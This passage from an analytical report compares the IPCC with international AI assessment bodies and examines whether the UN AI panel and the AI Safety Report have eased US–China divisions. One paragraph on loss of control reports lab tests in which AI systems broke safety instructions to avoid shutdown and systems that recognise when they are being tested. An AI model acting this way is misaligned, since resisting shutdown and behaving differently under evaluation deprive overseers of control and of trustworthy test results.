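| How long does a cycle take? | From under two years (first) to over seven (sixth) | About a year | One year |
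| What is excluded? | New research and policy prescriptions | Policy recommendations; in 2026, also topics such as bias and copyright | Military uses and policy prescriptions |

In 2025, the Group of 77 and China requested a plenary of governments, which would have made the UN Panel more like the IPCC. It might also have let the US and China fight over particular sentences, such as those on export controls or openly released models. Without a plenary, neither government can rewrite the panel's findings, though both can ignore them more easily.

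### China's record inside the IPCC

A Chinese scientist has co-chaired the IPCC's Working Group I in every assessment cycle since 1997: Ding Yihui, then Qin Dahe for two cycles, Zhai Panmao, and now Zhang Xiaoye. The IPCC pairs a co-chair from a developing country with one from a developed country, so a Chinese scientist and a Western one have shared responsibility for five successive reports on the physical science. This is the best evidence in China's record that joint authorship can last through political tension.

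The Chinese state's record is more mixed, and it has not always sided with the governments that most often resist changes to the reports. When the IPCC met in Hangzhou in February 2025, China and about 20 other countries backed a plan for plain-language overviews of the chapters, but the plan failed after Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and Algeria opposed it. China's part in disputes over finished summaries is harder to trace. As a middle-income country and the world's largest emitter, it had an obvious interest in the 2014 income figures, but that does not show what its delegates said. Official minutes have not helped much, and at the March 2026 session Germany, Belgium and France complained that draft reports of earlier meetings did not name the speakers.

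The main dispute in the current cycle is over the timetable. Many governments want all three working group reports by 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Others want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions published in 2029. According to Keating and colleagues, the Chinese hosts at Hangzhou favoured a longer schedule and warned that "compression in the timeline" could reduce participation, particularly from developing countries. Taipei Times (2025) also listed China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and India among the states that had resisted a 2028 deadline.

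China has been less prominent in the dispute since then. At the March 2026 session it joined eight other countries in asking to put the timetable on the agenda. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the failed October session in Addis Ababa names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the loudest supporters of the slower schedule. But *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) still lists China among the countries resisting the 2028 deadline.

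Beijing preferred a later date, but Zhang Xiaoye and a Dutch co-chair presented a compromise at a session in Lima in late 2025. It would have given reviewers more time and still finished all three reports by September 2028, before the stocktake ended. Governments did not agree to it. Zhang was acting as an elected officer of the IPCC, so Beijing's policy and Zhang's scientific opinion cannot be inferred from each other.

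The case for more time has some merit. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports India's argument that scientists in developing countries need time to participate meaningfully, and Saudi Arabia's that governments have limited capacity to review overlapping drafts. Critics suspect other motives. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the wider standoff, Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia compares countries opposing the faster schedule to those that have slowed UN talks on cutting emissions. Kari de Pryck of the University of Geneva sees both "obstruction" and legitimate concerns about inclusion. China, too, might have both motives, and it is not possible to tell them apart from its public arguments.

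The dispute has come close to halting the IPCC's work, which shows that a government can obstruct a scientific body without disputing any of its findings. Governments failed six times in a row to agree on a timetable, and in October 2026 they could not agree on a budget either. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they settled the 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, Zhang's French co-chair, warned that work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

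### Where AI differs from climate

Speed is the clearest difference. Each of the IPCC's first six cycles took longer than the one before. An AI assessment on the sixth cycle's schedule would have begun in October 2015, before Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. It would have ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Annual reports avoid much of this problem, but they leave governments little time to approve each line.

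Climate science and AI also differ in who holds the evidence. IPCC authors assess thousands of published papers, and public bodies collect much of the data behind them. In AI, companies hold much of the important evidence, including test results for unreleased models. Suleyman and colleagues argued that a panel that protected trade secrets could persuade companies to share sensitive details. Suleyman and Schmidt added that where companies refused, the panel could still collect everything public. Persuading companies to share would depend on the panel earning trust in both countries, while relying on public information would leave governments with an incomplete picture of the most advanced systems.

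AI's military value makes sharing harder still. Climate models confer no comparable advantage in war, whereas a finding about an AI system's skill at hacking may interest militaries as much as regulators. UNSCEAR's record suggests that military value does not rule out joint science, but UNSCEAR could study the harm from weapons tests without knowing how the bombs worked. An AI panel could similarly study accidents and misuse without access to military systems, though the separation is less clear when the same model can serve civilian and military users.

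The science of AI risk is also less settled than climate science was in 1988. The Villach consensus came three years before the IPCC, so the IPCC's founders already had a core of agreed findings. Trager (2024), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warns that an IPCC-like commission would face "significant scientific challenges" because research on advanced AI is limited. Suleyman and colleagues saw this gap as a reason to create a panel that would identify the questions most in need of research and help produce measures of AI capability where none existed. But inventing new measures is close to doing new research, which Suleyman and Schmidt had praised the IPCC for avoiding.

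A narrow scope might make agreement easier, but it could reduce political support for the panel. Suleyman and colleagues would confine the work to safety and security and leave other questions to other bodies. China and the Group of 77 would have less reason to defend a panel that ignored development and access to technology. Covering everything, however, would take longer and give the panel more to argue about.

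*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* summarises a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative for two separate efforts. The UN would bring governments together to build consensus on broad policy questions, even if this took longer. Another organisation would use independent academics to assess extreme risks quickly, and its findings would feed into the UN's work. The Safety Report and the UN Panel roughly fit this division, but the UN Panel has no stage at which governments negotiate a shared account of the evidence. Any such agreement would have to come later, in the Global Dialogue or in direct talks between Washington and Beijing.

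## Has shared science narrowed the US–China divide on AI so far?

American and Chinese scientists have endorsed a common account of AI's risks, but their governments now disagree more about the assessments themselves. In 2026 the United States stopped backing the Safety Report and voted against the UN Panel's members, while China supported both bodies. The two governments did open direct talks on AI that autumn, but their announcements give little reason to credit the assessments for those talks.

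### What the scientists agreed on

Maria Ressa, the UN Panel's co-chair, told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that national differences had not been the hardest part of writing the first report. She said members found it "remarkably easy to reach consensus across those lines" on most issues (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, transcript, 2026). She said the debate ranged from risks to opportunities, and members from developing countries pressed their colleagues to look for the opportunities.

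This is a co-chair's account of her own project, given to governments whose support the panel needs. The panel restricts access to its meetings and documents, so outsiders cannot see whether its Chinese and American members ever clashed. Ressa estimates that the members had only about a month to argue over the text, which left little time for the hardest questions.

Ressa acknowledged that when 40 scientists must agree, they move towards the middle ground, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. As a result, she said, governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A sceptical government may find this minimum easier to accept, but the text may also leave out the points on which the US and China most disagree.

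Some of the report's findings bear directly on the rivalry. The United Nations report gives these figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

China produced about a third of the notable models while holding 15% of the computing power. The comparison is rough because the computing figure leaves out any clusters that their owners keep secret, and the model count doesn't measure the models' quality. Even if both governments accepted these numbers, an American official might see a lead worth protecting with export restrictions, while a Chinese official might see the monopoly that China's diplomats complain about.

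The members were guarded about the politics behind the figures. Their section on who builds the most advanced models names the companies that dominate chip production but does not mention export restrictions. It places the chip designer Nvidia in the United States, the Dutch equipment maker ASML in Europe, and the Taiwanese company TSMC in "East Asia". The term "East Asia" avoids the question of Taiwan's status, although the members may have preferred to name regions, as they did for ASML.

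They were blunter about loss of control, writing that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so good test results are less reassuring than they used to be.

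Loss of control is a promising subject for cooperation between rivals because a system that escapes its developers' control would threaten their own country too. But each side also has a reason to hurry, in case the other gets ahead. The panel's members wrote that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could help companies and countries avoid a "race to the bottom". That is close to a recommendation, although both co-chairs insist that the panel doesn't make recommendations.

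### The American objections

The United States backed the 2025 edition of the Safety Report but not the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition names, did not answer a request for comment. Washington may have disliked the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

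The US refusal to back the report had little practical effect, because Bengio did not need American support to publish and American companies still reviewed the draft. But it weakens the argument that shared science can bridge the divide. Backing the report does not commit a government to any policy, so two rivals should have found it easy to agree on.

The United States has been more open about its objections to the UN Panel. Governments had created the panel without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states took no part.

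The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind", according to the UN summary of the meeting, and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide "economic and strategic competition". If AI is mainly a contest between states, a government has less reason to want a neutral body to describe it.

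In reply, Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, said that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's demand that developing countries have a fair say. Mexico defended the choice of members, praising the balance of disciplines and regions and the "reflection and diligence" behind the selection. Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel joined the European Union in welcoming the panel, so the United States disagreed with close allies as well as with China.

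The charge of overreach is weak against the panel itself, which can neither regulate nor prescribe policy. It fits the Global Dialogue better, since governments discuss policy there. Washington also has some reason to fear that the panel's role will grow, because in June China, the Philippines and the Group of 77 all asked the panel about recommendations that its mandate does not allow.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because the Russian member works at a state-controlled bank, which Ukraine saw as a possible conflict of interest. The first report offers a partial test of whether authoritarian governments are shaping the text through such members. The Chinese and Russian members signed it even though it warns of "authoritarian capture" and of AI surveillance that makes "societal control" easier. However, these passages were easier to sign because they name no government.

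The United States remains partly involved. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel that their government voted against. No American delegate spoke at the June briefing, but the White House sent an adviser, Katie Strickland, to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that she emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty in her remarks there.

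Some governments had questioned the panel's independence from companies before Tucker and colleagues published their critique in July. At the June briefing, Pakistan asked for safeguards against the influence of large technology companies, and the European Union asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to such companies. In response, Ressa cited members' continuing disclosures and limits on access to meetings.

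The matter continued in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Because both companies are American, the allegation could do more damage in Beijing and in developing countries, where officials already complain of American dominance, than in Washington.

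### Whether the assessments reach policy

The co-chairs argue that the panel can influence both governments because it does not tell either what to do. In the United Nations transcript of the launch on 1 July, Ressa says this restraint makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". A reporter from AFP objected that the IPCC had spent years describing the science of climate change and "it didn't work". Bengio answered that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and that the Global Dialogue exists to handle the preferences.

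This division of labour depends on a forum whose future is uncertain. Participants in a discussion held on 23 July by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, noted that the panel has a three-year term and that the Global Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

Participants in the same discussion also made the most specific claim of influence on China. According to Tanner and colleagues, they said that three categories from the Safety Report (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) "appear in Chinese AI law" and are driving further work to track risks. Misuse covers deliberate harm done with AI, malfunctions are failures of the systems themselves, and systemic risks arise from AI's wide use across society.

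The claim is plausible but poorly documented. The published summary does not name the speakers or identify a law, an article or a date, so it does not show that Chinese officials took the categories from the Safety Report. They could have arrived at similar categories independently, since many experts divide AI risks in roughly this way. China was also calling for rules and tests based on levels of risk in October 2023, before the Safety Report first appeared. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese legal text that cites the report, or a drafter's account of using it.

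Chinese state media have at least reported warnings about AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. China Daily covered the 2026 Safety Report and quoted Bengio on the "daunting challenges" of rapid progress. But both articles were in English, so they are better evidence of what China wants foreigners to read than of what its officials believe.

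Language may also limit the UN Panel's reach inside China. The UN's web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the executive summary in all six official UN languages, including Chinese, but the full report only in English and French.

Some participants at the Brookings discussion thought that Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Others thought that recent American actions and the release of more powerful models had already begun to shift their views. In both accounts, events would influence Chinese policymakers more than reports do.

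The clearest example of the Safety Report's influence in the Brookings summary comes from the United States. According to the summary, the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, draw on both the Safety Report and a report the state commissioned. The assessment therefore appears to have shaped law in the state where many leading AI companies are based, even though the federal government would not endorse the next edition.

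US officials have also acted on a danger that the UN Panel describes. The panel's preliminary report devotes a long box to Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to find flaws in widely used software, which can help attackers as well as defenders. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable 5. The models returned just before the report came out. Washington evidently took the risks of such models seriously, but it acted alone and before the panel had published, so the US and China could agree on these risks and still respond separately.

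Governments' priorities are another obstacle. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most other groups ranked safety first, but governments alone ranked capacity-building first, and China's requests to the panel are consistent with that ranking. The published result does not show how China or the United States ranked the topics, but Strickland's emphasis on adoption and growth suggests that safety was not Washington's main concern in Geneva either.

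The panel may still have widened the UN debate. Several participants at Brookings thought its report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. They also saw growing agreement across international meetings about which risks matter, and attributed it partly to the two assessments. Even the Russian delegate, who spent much of his time in June on inequality, asked the co-chairs how people could oversee AI that helps to build its own successors. These are signs of influence on the agenda, but they don't show that the United States or China has changed what it does.

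Outside the UN, China has been recruiting members for WAICO while the United States has been expanding Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including the European Union. Some participants at Brookings feared that the two initiatives together would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

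### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The participants doubted that the UN could achieve much that autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving openly released models. Two months later, the governments took a step in that direction. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

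Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America (2026) reported a more concrete claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side put this in a written statement.

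The assessments aren't needed to explain anything in these accounts. The Chinese phrase about human control closely follows the wording of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced before work on the Safety Report had begun. Military decisions fall outside the UN Panel's mandate. The incident channel fits the assessments' warnings better, but the governments had other reasons to want one, including the hacking abilities of the newest models. Officials may have used the reports to prepare for the talks, but there would be little public evidence of it.

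The timing also complicates the argument that shared science helps bridge the divide, because the two governments evidently did not need to support the same assessment before they could talk. The United States opened a direct channel with China seven months after voting against the UN Panel and without returning to the Safety Report.

They may have more use for one now. An incident channel works only if both sides know what to report, and definitions of an AI incident still vary. The Brookings participants warned that differing methods could make reports hard to compare across places, and noted that New York and California had coordinated their definitions for this reason. The UN Panel's members have also said that AI testing lacks comparable standards. Scientists from both countries could help draft such definitions without settling who should lead in AI or who may buy advanced chips.
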